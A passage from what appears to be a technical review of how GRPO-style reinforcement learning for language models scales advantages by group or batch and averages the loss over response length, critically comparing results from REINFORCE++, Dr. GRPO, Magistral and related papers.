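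The gains did not carry over to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH problems of all levels, 68% of which it could solve at the start. Accuracy on the training problems, averaged over the last part of training, was 85.9% with the division and 86.1% without, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across three runs. IS-GRPO reached 87.1%. With a harder training set, accuracy on AMC competition problems was about 6 points higher with the division, but each method was run only once.

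Ge and colleagues attribute the null result mainly to the small number of unsolved problems, whose success rates were similar. They also note that with groups of eight, the division can reweight one mixed group against another by a factor of at most 1.5. IS-GRPO also benefits because it stops selecting prompts that the model always solves, so its lead may come more from avoiding unanimous groups than from curvature.

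A workshop abstract for *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* described the gains as consistent across GSM8K and synthetic tasks, but gave no figures. The full paper leaves out the synthetic tasks and limits its claim to training sets whose unsolved prompts vary in difficulty.

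## Scaling by group or by batch in training experiments

Dividing every advantage by one standard deviation, computed over the whole batch, keeps advantages at a steady size without changing each prompt's relative weight. Several teams have compared this with GRPO's division by each group's own standard deviation and reached conflicting conclusions. Some of these conclusions only seem to conflict, because people use "batch normalization" for two procedures that behave very differently.

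### Two procedures with one name

Suppose a batch contains $N$ responses from several prompts. Batch standardization treats them all as one large group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(r)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(r)}.$$

Batch-level scaling subtracts the mean $\bar r$ of the response's own group, and uses the batch only for the denominator:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(r - \bar r)}.$$

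For example, a batch might contain two programming prompts, one easy and one hard, with four responses each. The reward is the share of tests that a program passes.

| Prompt | Rewards | Batch standardization | Batch-level scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.31, 0.93, 1.23, 1.23 | −1.63, 0, 0.82, 0.82 |
| Hard | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | −1.23, −1.23, −0.93, −0.31 | −0.82, −0.82, 0, 1.63 |

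Batch standardization pushes down every response to the hard prompt, including the best one, and pushes up every response to the easy prompt, including the worst. With batch-level scaling, the best response to the hard prompt gets one of the two largest advantages in the batch. (Some implementations of batch-level scaling may divide by the standard deviation of the raw rewards instead. That would shrink all eight advantages in the last column by the same factor, 2.65.)

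The batch mean is still a valid baseline. In a large batch, a single response hardly affects it, so on average it cancels out of the gradient as a constant would. Both procedures therefore follow the gradient of the average reward, divided by a number that all prompts share, but one gives noisier estimates of it. If the length of a response's gradient is unrelated to its reward, the noise is roughly proportional to the average squared distance between reward and baseline. This distance equals the variance of the prompt's rewards plus the squared distance between the prompt's mean reward and the baseline. For either prompt in the example, it is 0.015 with the group mean and 0.015 + 0.09 = 0.105 with the batch mean, which is seven times as much.

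With 0/1 rewards the problem is milder. A correct response can't score below the batch mean, so a prompt's advantages are all negative only if all its responses are wrong. If a batch contains an easy prompt that the model solves seven times out of eight and a hard one that it never solves, batch standardization gives each wrong answer to the hard prompt an advantage of −0.88, while batch-level scaling gives it zero.

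### The theoretical case for a common scale

In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for replacing group statistics with batch statistics. Their basic method standardizes across the batch and works even with one response per prompt. A second version, "with baseline", also scales at the batch level. None of their three objections to GRPO's z-scores is quite right as stated.

Bias in the z-score is harmful when a response's expected z-score isn't proportional to its reward's distance from the true mean. This happens when a prompt's rewards are normally distributed but not, as noted earlier, when they are 0 or 1. One objection is that the z-score is biased, based on a proof that, for normally distributed rewards, the expected z-score differs from this distance. That test is too strict, because dividing by any fixed number other than 1 also fails it.

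They also warn that advantages explode if a group's rewards are nearly equal, because the standard deviation approaches zero. But no z-score can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for groups of eight. Batch statistics permit much larger advantages. In a batch of 1,024 responses, the limit is about 32 for batch standardization and about 30 for batch-level scaling with groups of eight.

Finally, they suggest that a policy trained to beat other responses to the same prompt will overfit to that prompt. But subtracting the group mean only multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, and their own version with a baseline also subtracts that mean.

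A better argument for a common scale is that it keeps the average reward as the objective. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training agents that act over several turns, develops a version of this argument. It uses the mirror learning framework, in which each update maximizes the expected advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. If the penalty meets certain conditions, no update makes the policy worse, and the policy converges to an optimal one. PPO's clipped objective fits this framework. Dividing all advantages by the same number multiplies the whole clipped objective by a constant, so the same policy maximizes it. Dividing by each group's standard deviation multiplies each prompt's part of the objective by a different number, which can violate the conditions.

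This can go wrong once prompts share parameters. For example, moving from policy A to policy B in the earlier comparison of objectives raises the arcsine score but lowers the average success rate.

The guarantee is modest in practice. It assumes that each update finds the exact maximum, which a few gradient steps on a neural network don't do. It also requires treating a whole response as one action. REINFORCE++ with a baseline uses batch-level scaling, but Hu, Fu and colleagues list it among the methods without a guarantee because it works token by token. The scaling is neutral only without a KL penalty in the loss, and their training runs had one, with a coefficient of 0.002.

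Those runs trained two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, and BFCL v4, a benchmark of calls to software functions, with eight attempts per task. Starting from Qwen2.5, SeeUPO reached an average success rate of 53.1%, compared with 40.9% for GRPO. But in a separate comparison, batch-level scaling, group scaling and no scaling performed about equally well within SeeUPO. The improvement over GRPO therefore probably comes from SeeUPO's other main change, updating the policy one turn at a time, starting from the last turn.

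### The evidence for REINFORCE++

Hu, Liu and colleagues compare their two versions with GRPO on several tasks:

| Task | Model | Batch procedure | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, learned reward | Llama 3, 8B | standardization | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Logic puzzles | Qwen2.5, 7B | standardization | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics, tested on AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | standardization | 19.0 | 21.0 |
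| Same run, tested on AMC 2023 | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | standardization | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| Same run, tested on MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | standardization | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics with Python | Qwen2.5, 7B | batch-level scaling | 22.6 | 24.1 |

REINFORCE++ and GRPO tied in the chat experiment, even though REINFORCE++ sampled only one response per prompt and GRPO sampled four. In the mathematics run, which used eight responses per prompt, the scores differed by less than one question on each of the two competition tests (AIME has 30 questions and the AMC set has 40). The two methods in the last row differ in how they estimate the KL penalty as well as in scaling, so that row does not isolate the effect of scaling. None of these results includes the spread across runs.

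The gap is largest on logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. More characters make a puzzle harder. GRPO did slightly better than the other method with two or three characters and worse with four or more. With eight characters, a number absent from training, GRPO scored 20 and the other method scored 36. But the model trained with GRPO also wrote shorter answers, about 600 tokens instead of 1,000. The comparison also used the same hyperparameters for both methods, and a learning rate that suits one advantage scale may not suit another.

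The most dramatic result comes from training on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and testing on AIME 2025. GRPO reached 95% on the training questions and 0% on the test. REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the training questions and solved 2.5% of the test questions with one attempt and 40% with sixteen. Hu, Liu and colleagues call GRPO's result catastrophic overfitting. However, REINFORCE++ had also learned less of the training set, so it would have been fairer to compare it with an earlier GRPO checkpoint.

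The two test scores for REINFORCE++ are also hard to reconcile. If they come from sixteen attempts at each of 30 questions, the model must have solved twelve questions exactly once each. Normally a model solves some questions repeatedly and others never. If the true success rate averages 2.5%, the expected share of questions solved at least once in sixteen attempts is at most 33%, and it reaches that only if all questions are equally hard. I would not put much weight on this experiment.

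*REINFORCE++* claims in its abstract that each version is more stable and performs better in its domain. The table supports the more cautious limitations section, apparently from an earlier draft, which says that REINFORCE++ is comparable to GRPO but not clearly better when test questions resemble the training questions. That section also leaves open how the method behaves in runs of 3,000 steps or more.

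### Tests on Qwen3 models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested common training techniques in a single code base. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using both the pretrained base versions and "aligned" versions that had already been trained further. Each training set had 5,000 mathematics problems. The easy set came from GSM8K and the simplest level of MATH, and the medium and hard sets came from DeepMath, a harder collection. Each step used 128 prompts with eight responses each, and a program checked the responses. They measured performance as accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

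Hu, Liu and colleagues cite this study as independent validation of REINFORCE++, but the two papers share an author, Jian Hu. The study reports its results as smoothed curves rather than final scores. The shaded bands show how much each curve fluctuates during training, not how much repeated runs differ, and the published configuration has a single random seed, 42.

**Reward scale.** They report that group z-scores worked well at every reward scale they tried, whereas batch standardization improved more steadily when the scale was large. The effect of scale on batch standardization is hard to explain from the formula. With only two possible rewards, any change of scale, such as from 0/1 to −1/1, multiplies all rewards by one constant and adds another, and batch standardization removes both. The runs also had no KL penalty whose relative weight could change. Unless some other part of the code,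 such as a cap on rewards, depends on the scale, the batch-standardized runs had the same advantages and should have differed only by chance.

Hu, Liu and colleagues similarly advise using rewards of −1 and 1 with their basic method. A possible explanation is that this method subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, so doubling the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers halves the penalty's relative weight.

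**Removing the standard deviation.** Liu, Liu and colleagues next removed the division from batch standardization. On the easy data this made training more stable and more accurate, while on the hard data it made little difference. (Their formula for the undivided version subtracts the group mean, although the text describes a batch-level mean. If the formula is what they ran, the baseline changed along with the scale.)

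They attribute the result to the shrinking standard deviation of the rewards. On easy data the model soon gets nearly everything right, and dividing by the small standard deviation produces very large gradients. This is partly right, since the division doubles every advantage at a success rate of 50% and multiplies it by 5.9 at 97%. But all advantages in a batch are multiplied by the same number, which changes the step size but not the relative weight of the prompts. Their comparison with the "difficulty bias" described in the Dr. GRPO paper is therefore mistaken for this test.

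An adaptive optimizer would normally compensate for a change of scale, but it may have been too slow here. With the usual settings, Adam's running average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, and these runs were configured for at most 500. Without division by the standard deviation, the gradients shrink as the model learns the data, and the steps shrink with them. Removing the division would then act like a learning rate that decays automatically. This would also explain the results on the hard data, where the standard deviation stayed high and the two versions differed by a nearly constant factor. If this explanation is right, keeping the division and lowering the learning rate late in training should work just as well.

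The third test kept the group mean and compared the group's standard deviation with the batch's, on both base models and on easy and hard data. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that the batch version performed clearly better. This is their most relevant experiment because it directly compares the z-score advantage with batch-level scaling. They again attribute the result to update size, since the batch's larger standard deviation makes the updates smaller and safer. If they are right, a lower learning rate might have given GRPO the same benefit.

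They then combined batch-level scaling with a loss that weights all tokens equally, and called the result Lite PPO. It outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on the base models. On the small base model, it kept improving, while GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed. Lite PPO differs from GRPO in both its scaling and how it averages over tokens, and from DAPO in several other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped. They recommend the combination only for base models. Aligned models gained only about 2% from training in their baseline runs, which leaves little room for any technique to make a difference.

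### Small or no differences in larger systems

Mistral uses batch-level scaling in *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning models. It subtracts the group mean and then standardizes the advantages within each minibatch, the set of responses used for one optimizer step. Mistral compared this with scaling by group and with no scaling, found no significant difference in benchmark performance or in how fast the responses grew longer, and kept the minibatch version. The report does not give the model size or the number of runs for this comparison, so "no significant difference" is a judgement from the curves rather than the result of a statistical test.

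Mistral's training data makes the null result less surprising. Mistral sampled 16 solutions to each mathematics problem and removed problems that the model never solved or solved too often. This left 38,000 of about 501,000 usable problems. Group scaling mainly changes the weight of very easy and very hard prompts, and the filter removed most of those. If the remaining success rates were all between 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the weights would differ by at most 25%, even in very large groups.

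Mistral's training recipe also drops groups whose advantages are all zero. The squared advantages then average 1 within each remaining group under group-level scaling and over the whole minibatch under batch-level scaling, so the two methods produce advantages of the same overall size. If Mistral used this recipe in its comparison, the comparison avoids the main confounder in the Qwen3 experiments.

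The small bonus for language consistency should have favoured batch-level scaling. A correct, well-formatted answer earns 1.0, and consistent use of the user's language earns another 0.1. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct and one of them mixes languages. Group scaling gives that response an advantage of −2.65, equal in magnitude to that of the only correct answer in a group of eight. Without scaling, it gets −0.09. Mistral saw no harm from this, perhaps because such groups were rare or because language consistency is easy to learn.

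ScaleRL, a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues, compared normalization by prompt and by batch using far more computing power. Hu, Liu and colleagues report that its experiments were on the scale of 16,000 GPU-hours and found the batch version "slightly superior" in both compute efficiency and final performance. They present this as confirmation of their method, but a slight advantage at that scale is also close to Mistral's finding that the choice hardly matters. They also cite DLER (2025), which shortened a model's answers by cutting off long ones during training, and where accuracy declined with group scaling but remained stable with batch-wise normalization. Changing what earns a reward may matter more for this choice than adding compute.

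### Graded rewards in a retrieval task

The strongest evidence against batch standardization comes from a task with very different rewards. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to add useful words to search queries and documents so that a search engine would match them better. The reward was NDCG, a score between 0 and 1 for how high the relevant documents rank. Because a query's reward depends on how the model rewrote the documents, the team estimated it by averaging over random combinations of rewrites.

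GRPO's z-scores failed here in a way that could not happen with 0/1 rewards. Random sampling left a variance of about $10^{-5}$ in the rewards, or a standard deviation of about 0.003. When all rewrites of a text were equally good, their rewards differed only by this noise, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarged it to a standard deviation of 1.

Batch standardization failed for the reason shown in the two-prompt example. Some queries are much harder than others, so most rewrites of an easy query got positive advantages and most rewrites of a hard one got negative advantages, whatever their quality. On NFCorpus, one of the study's three datasets, training this way raised the score only from 0.363 to about 0.365 with a search engine that matches individual words, and lowered it from 0.371 to about 0.35 with one that compares meanings.

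The best method subtracted the group mean without dividing, and scored 0.403 and 0.384. It also rescaled the advantages of queries, relevant documents and irrelevant documents by different factors. Without that rescaling, irrelevant documents dominated the updates because there were so many of them, and centring did about as badly as batch standardization. The experiment therefore shows that centring works well in combination with the rescaling, but not how group z-scores would have done with the same rescaling.

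Liu, Li and colleagues tested only the basic form of REINFORCE++. Batch-level scaling would have avoided both problems they describe, because it compares each rewrite with others of the same text and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps noise of 0.003 small. Their result is evidence against using the batch mean as a baseline, but not against dividing by the batch standard deviation.

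### Why the results disagree

The retrieval study's conclusion against batch standardization and the Qwen3 experiments' conclusion in favor of batch-level scaling can both be true, since only standardization subtracts the batch mean. Confusing the two methods matters most when prompts differ widely in average reward, because the batch mean is then a poor baseline for most of them.

The remaining disagreement is over whether to scale by group or by batch. For 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, as in most of the mathematics experiments, the choice should in theory have a small effect, because it changes the relative weights of mixed groups (those with both correct and incorrect answers) by a factor of at most 1.5. If one method collapses while the other keeps improving, the cause is therefore more likely to be step size or chance than the weighting of easy and hard prompts. Graded rewards have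 no such limit, because a group's standard deviation can be arbitrarily small.

Step size is a plausible cause because it differs between the methods even at the same nominal learning rate. Which method takes larger steps depends on details of the code. Suppose 30% of groups are all correct, 30% are all wrong, and the rest are evenly split. In the split groups, the z-scores are ±1. Batch-level scaling gives ±1.58 if the program divides by the standard deviation of the centred rewards, and ±1 if it uses the raw rewards. The ratio between the methods' step sizes also changes during training as the share of unanimous groups changes. A study that tunes the learning rate for one method and reuses it for the others may mostly be measuring these differences in step size.

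The difficulty of the data affects both causes. When success rates fall in a narrow range, as in Mistral's filtered problems, the weighting changes little. When the model soon masters the data, as in the easy Qwen3 runs, the batch's standard deviation shrinks. Results on one of these kinds of data don't predict results on the other.

Differences between methods can also arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 6 runs per method if the standard deviation across runs is 0.6 points, and about 23 if it is 1.2. Ge and colleagues found both standard deviations in their repeated runs. None of the comparisons in this section includes a spread over even a few runs.

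### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment could isolate the weighting of prompts by comparing group z-scores with batch-level scaling, after multiplying each batch's z-scores by a constant that makes the two sets of advantages equally large on average. The two methods would then differ only in how much weight they give each group. Running the experiment on one dataset with a narrow range of difficulty and another with a wide range would test the theory, since the gap between the methods should be larger on the second.

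An experiment to isolate the effect of the baseline should use the same denominator for batch standardization and batch-level scaling, so that they differ only in which mean they subtract. In theory, models trained with the two methods should learn the same things at different speeds, and the speeds should differ most where average rewards vary most between prompts.

Measuring the effect of step size requires comparing batch-level scaling with plain mean-centring, tuning the learning rate and decay schedule separately for each. Within any one batch, the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor. If one method still performs better after tuning, the reason must be how that factor changes during training.

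A simple control is to compare two sets of runs that use batch standardization, one with rewards of 0 and 1 and the other with rewards of −1 and 1. Without a KL penalty, both should give the same result, so any gap between them measures the experiment's noise. A difference between methods that is no larger than this gap needs no explanation beyond noise.

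## Response length and the size of the update

Each response has one advantage, but the training objective has a term for every token. The method of averaging these terms over responses of different lengths determines how length affects the update. The original GRPO's method favors shorter responses among correct answers and longer responses among wrong ones.

### Three ways to average the loss

Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the term for token $t$ of response $i$. At the first gradient step on a batch, its gradient is the response's advantage times the gradient of that token's log-probability. Three averages are common:

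$$\underbrace{\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}}_{\text{response average (GRPO)}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sum_j |y_j|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}}_{\text{token average (DAPO)}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{G\,L}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}}_{\text{fixed constant (Dr. GRPO)}}$$

Here $L$ is any number that stays the same throughout training, such as the maximum length of a response.

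Suppose a group has four responses, two correct and two wrong, with one of each 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. The z-scores are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. With $L = 2{,}000$, the weight on each token, in ten-thousandths, is:

| Response | Response average | Token average | Fixed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +25 | +4.5 | +1.25 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +2.5 | +4.5 | +1.25 |
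| Wrong, 100 tokens | −25 | −4.5 | −1.25 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −2.5 | −4.5 | −1.25 |

Under the response average, each token of the short correct answer gets ten times as much reinforcement as each token of the long one, and each token of the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty. The other two averages weight all tokens in the group equally, as does the policy gradient, which does not divide by length.

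Under the token average, a long response contributes more to the loss in total, ten times as much in this example. It also contains ten times as many choices to reinforce or discourage, and the policy gradient gives it the same larger share. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that long responses dominate the loss under this average. The resulting problem is noise from long responses rather than a bias towards them.

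The token average comes in two versions. In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) write DAPO's objective with the group's token count as the divisor, while the code in *What Broke & Why* divides by the token count of the whole batch. Dividing by the group's total gives less weight to prompts with long responses. If one group averages 200 tokens per response and another 2,000, each token in the second counts a tenth as much. It also keeps a little of the length effect, because a response's own length is part of the total. If the other seven responses in a group of eight average 550 tokens, a token in a 100-token response gets 1.23 times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token one. This difference practically disappears when the divisor is the total for a batch of a thousand responses.

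### Why correct answers get shorter and wrong ones longer

Suppose a model has found the right answer and can either stop at 100 tokens or keep checking its work until it reaches 1,000. Both responses get the same advantage, but the response average gives the decision to stop ten times the weight of the decision to continue. Stopping becomes more likely even though it earns no more reward. If the model will be wrong either way, the update discourages both choices, but it discourages stopping ten times as strongly, so the model learns to continue.

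If the model stops equally often in both situations, these two pushes are equally strong on average, because a group's centred advantages sum to zero. If the model can't tell the situations apart, both pushes act on the same decision and cancel. If it can, correct answers get shorter and wrong ones longer, so the average length falls on prompts the model usually solves and rises on those it usually fails. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dependence on accuracy.

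The general result follows from the identity behind REINFORCE. For any fixed function $f$ of the response, $\mathbb{E}[f(y)\,s(y)] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f(y)]$, where $s(y)$ is the gradient of the response's log-probability. Applying it to the leave-one-out advantage with the response average gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_i-\bar r_{-i}\big)\frac{s_i}{|y_i|}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\Big]\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r] \;+\; \nabla \operatorname{Cov}\Big(r,\frac{1}{|y|}\Big).$$

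The first term improves the expected reward, and the second strengthens the association between high reward and short responses. Dividing by a fixed constant leaves only the first term, multiplied by a constant.

The length dependence comes from the loss average, and the signs and sizes of the advantages determine whether it favors shorter or longer responses. Neither centring nor z-scoring creates the second term. With 0/1 rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation scales both terms by the same factor on each prompt. Without any centring, a response average with rewards of 0 and 1 would maximize $\mathbb{E}[r/|y|]$, the expected reward per token, which favors only short correct answers. With rewards of −1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, it would favor only long wrong answers.

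*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a paper on finding many objects in one image, describes a case where the push is towards shorter outputs. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, and the extra weight on their tokens encouraged the model to list fewer objects. The paper proposes the fixed constant as a remedy.

### The Dr. GRPO experiments

Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this asymmetry in GRPO while examining why responses grow longer during reasoning training. They argued that the loss average could cause part of the growth, which many researchers had taken as a sign that models were learning to reflect on their work.

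They also found the same division by response length in all five open-source PPO programs they examined: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The published PPO objective does not include it, and code from before GRPO already had this mismatch. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every training sequence has the same length and taking the mean is harmless. PPO gets its advantages from a value network rather than by comparing responses within a group, so this is further evidence that the asymmetry does not depend on that comparison.

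For their main experiment, they trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on questions from MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. Under both methods, responses at first grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, only GRPO's responses kept growing. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

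In a second comparison, using Llama-3.2-3B, reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO raised the original model's average benchmark score only from 3.3% to 6.8%. It raised the score of a version further pretrained on mathematical text from 6.0% to 14.8%, and that of a version additionally pretrained on questions joined to their answers from 0.1% to 20.7%. With GRPO, accuracy and response length increased together, which could look like the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length.

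These results fit the theory, but Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Removing that division gives relatively less weight to very hard prompts, where wrong answers are common and the response average would tend to increase length, so it could have slowed the growth by itself. Mistral's comparison of scaling methods found no significant difference in length growth, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for a different model and loss.

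Another measurement by Liu, Chen and colleagues suggests that the asymmetry is not the main reason for long reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO. On 500 MATH questions, they compared its responses with those of the base model from which it started. Average lengths, in characters, were:

| Responses | Base model | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
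| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Correct and wrong answers both grew about eightfold, although the asymmetry should have lengthened wrong answers relative to correct ones. Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as correct ones before training and 1.65 times as long afterwards. Training turned many wrong answers into correct ones, so the questions in each group changed, and the averages exclude responses that reached the length limit. Still, a bias that shortens correct answers cannot explain why they became eight times longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues think wrong answers are longer mainly because they tend to come from harder questions.

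### Comparing averages without changing the advantage

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, compared the response average and the token average while keeping GRPO's z-scores. They trained three Qwen2.5 base models on 8,523 of the harder MATH problems for 160 steps. They also tested their own method, which learns how much weight to give each response according to its length. The average accuracies on eight mathematics benchmarks were:

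| Model | Response average | Token average | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.9% | 36.5% | 37.8% |
| 3B | 42.8% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| 7B | 51.8% | 51.9% | 53.5% |

The first two methods differ by at most 0.6 points, and their response lengths were also similar. On the 3-billion-parameter model, responses under the response average peaked near 950 tokens in the first few steps, then settled at 680–700, compared with 660–690 for the other two methods. In a short run with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the choice of average made little difference.

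λ-GRPO starts from the token average and multiplies each response's weight by a factor that depends on how far its length is from the group mean. If $z_i$ is that distance in standard deviations, the method computes $g_i = (1 + z_i/9)^\lambda$ and passes these values through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights with a fixed sum. Positive values of $\lambda$ favor long responses, negative values favor short ones, and zero treats them equally. The effect is mild. With $\lambda = 1$, a response one standard deviation longer than average gets 1.25 times the weight of one that is one standard deviation shorter.

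The program learns $\lambda$ by gradient steps on the same objective as the model. This objective increases when responses with positive advantages get more weight and those with negative advantages get less, so $\lambda$ falls when wrong answers are longer. The method then gives long responses less weight, which moves it towards the response average. Wang, Zhao and colleagues present this as letting the model choose its own preference, but $\lambda$ only tracks which lengths currently earn high rewards, not which weighting would train the model best. The gains of 1.0 to 1.9 points over GRPO may still be real, but the paper reports no spread across training runs.

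Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Balanced Aggregation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt, and changed only the average in DAPO. They tested the response average, the token average and a balanced average, which computes separate token averages for correct and wrong responses and weights each by its number of responses.

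They object that the token average gives wrong answers more total weight than correct ones when the wrong ones are longer. They call this a bias, but the policy gradient has the same property. For 0/1 rewards, changing the relative weight of correct and wrong responses barely affects the direction of a prompt's average update, because reinforcing correct responses and discouraging wrong ones both push along $\nabla p$. In large groups, the token and balanced averages should therefore differ only in their noise and in how much weight they give each prompt.

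As evidence of the bias, Huang and colleagues show that the training loss stayed far above zero with the token average and close to zero with the other two. Response lengths explain this difference, because the loss at the first step on a batch is minus the weighted average of the advantages. If a group has one correct response of 100 tokens and one wrong response of 1,000, the token average gives a loss of $(1{,}000 - 100)/1{,}100 = 0.82$, while the response and balanced averages give zero whatever the lengths. We can therefore infer from the curves that wrong answers were longer, but we can't infer that the gradients were worse.

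The accuracy results are more informative. Averaged over six benchmarks in mathematics and programming, the best accuracy during training and the accuracy at the final step were:

| Training data and model | Response average | Token average | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, 7B | 35.8% → 34.5% | 36.0% → 33.6% | 36.3% → 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, 1.7B | 49.5% → 44.8% | 48.8% → 43.6% | 49.3% → 47.0% |
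| Polaris, 7B | 34.1% → 31.7% | 35.4% → 32.9% | 34.2% → 33.2% |
| Polaris, 1.7B | 48.1% → 46.1% | 48.4% → 43.5% | 48.8% → 46.4% |

The peaks differ by at most 1.3 points in any row, but accuracy fell furthest from its peak with the token average in all four settings. If the averages were equally stable, that would happen by chance about once in 81 tries. Noise from long wrong answers would explain the larger drops, since both alternatives give those answers less weight.

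Huang and colleagues also conclude that the token average suits the 7-billion-parameter model, whose response lengths vary more, while the response average suits the smaller model, whose wrong and correct answers differ more in length. The table only partly supports this. On DAPO-17k, the larger model finished with higher accuracy under the response average, and on Polaris, the smaller model had a slightly higher peak under the token average. With only two models, it is also hard to tell whether response lengths or some other difference between the models explains the results.

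### When removing the division makes responses longer

The asymmetry predicts that removing the division by length could make responses longer or shorter overall. Liu, Yin and colleagues found a case in which they became much longer. They worked with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole response:

$$\rho_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

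The exponent in GSPO's importance ratio puts a factor of $1/|y_i|$ into the gradient, just as averaging over a response's tokens does. LUSPO multiplies each response's term by its length to cancel that factor. Replacing GSPO with LUSPO raised the average response length on the validation data from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and from 6,757 to 11,014 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 11.8% to 14.7% for the 7B model and from 76.7% to 83.6% for the 30B model.

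Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the shorter responses under GSPO to clipping. GSPO clips whole responses, and their settings allowed probabilities to rise slightly further than they could fall. This removed more wrong responses than correct ones, so the remaining updates mostly reinforced correct answers, and dividing by length favored the shorter ones. That explanation fits the theory, but multiplying by length also makes the gradients thousands of times larger. An adaptive optimizer largely compensates for this, but if the code also limits the gradient norm, the limit would take effect far more often. Comparing the two methods with gradients of similar size would be more convincing.

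The training data can also reverse the trend. A vision-language model's responses became drastically shorter during GSPO training on ViRL39K, a set of questions about images. When the training data also included the harder mathematics problems from DAPO-17k, the responses grew longer under the same loss. Changes in length are therefore poor evidence of bias unless the comparison uses the same prompts.

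### Training on only correct or only wrong answers

The division by length should favor short responses when an update uses only correct answers, and long responses when it uses only wrong ones. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained models both ways by computing GRPO's advantages from the full groups and then discarding either the wrong or the correct responses before the update.

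A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 34.0% when trained on correct answers only, to 35.0% on wrong answers only, and to 36.4% on both. The gains from either half alone are less surprising given that, without the length effect, each half of the update pushes along $\nabla p$ on average, though the two weight prompts differently. In large groups, the weight is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for correct answers only, which favors hard prompts, and $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for wrong answers only, which favors easy ones.

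When they limited responses to 8,192 tokens at test time, the model trained on wrong answers lost more accuracy. They took this as evidence that correct answers help a model fit its training data, which had the same limit. But the division by length offers another explanation, since it would have taught that model to write longer responses. They therefore repeated the experiment with the unbiased variant of GRPO that Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed. The losses of accuracy, in percentage points, were:

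| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers only, standard GRPO | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Correct answers only, standard GRPO | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Wrong answers only, length bias removed | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Correct answers only, length bias removed | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The gap between the two kinds of training shrank from 1.5 to 1.2 points on AIME and from 2.4 to 1.7 on AMC. This reduction could be noise, because when Mu and colleagues repeatedly evaluated a similar model with the same number of attempts per question, its average scores varied by up to 0.8 points on AIME and 0.5 on AMC. They also don't specify whether they removed the division by the standard deviation as well as the division by length in the retest. But most of the gap remained, so the length division probably isn't its main cause.

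## Noise in learned rewards

A learned reward is an estimate of quality, so part of the difference between two rewards is error. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes a group's advantages equally large whether its responses differ in quality or only in reward error.

### Signal and noise in a z-score

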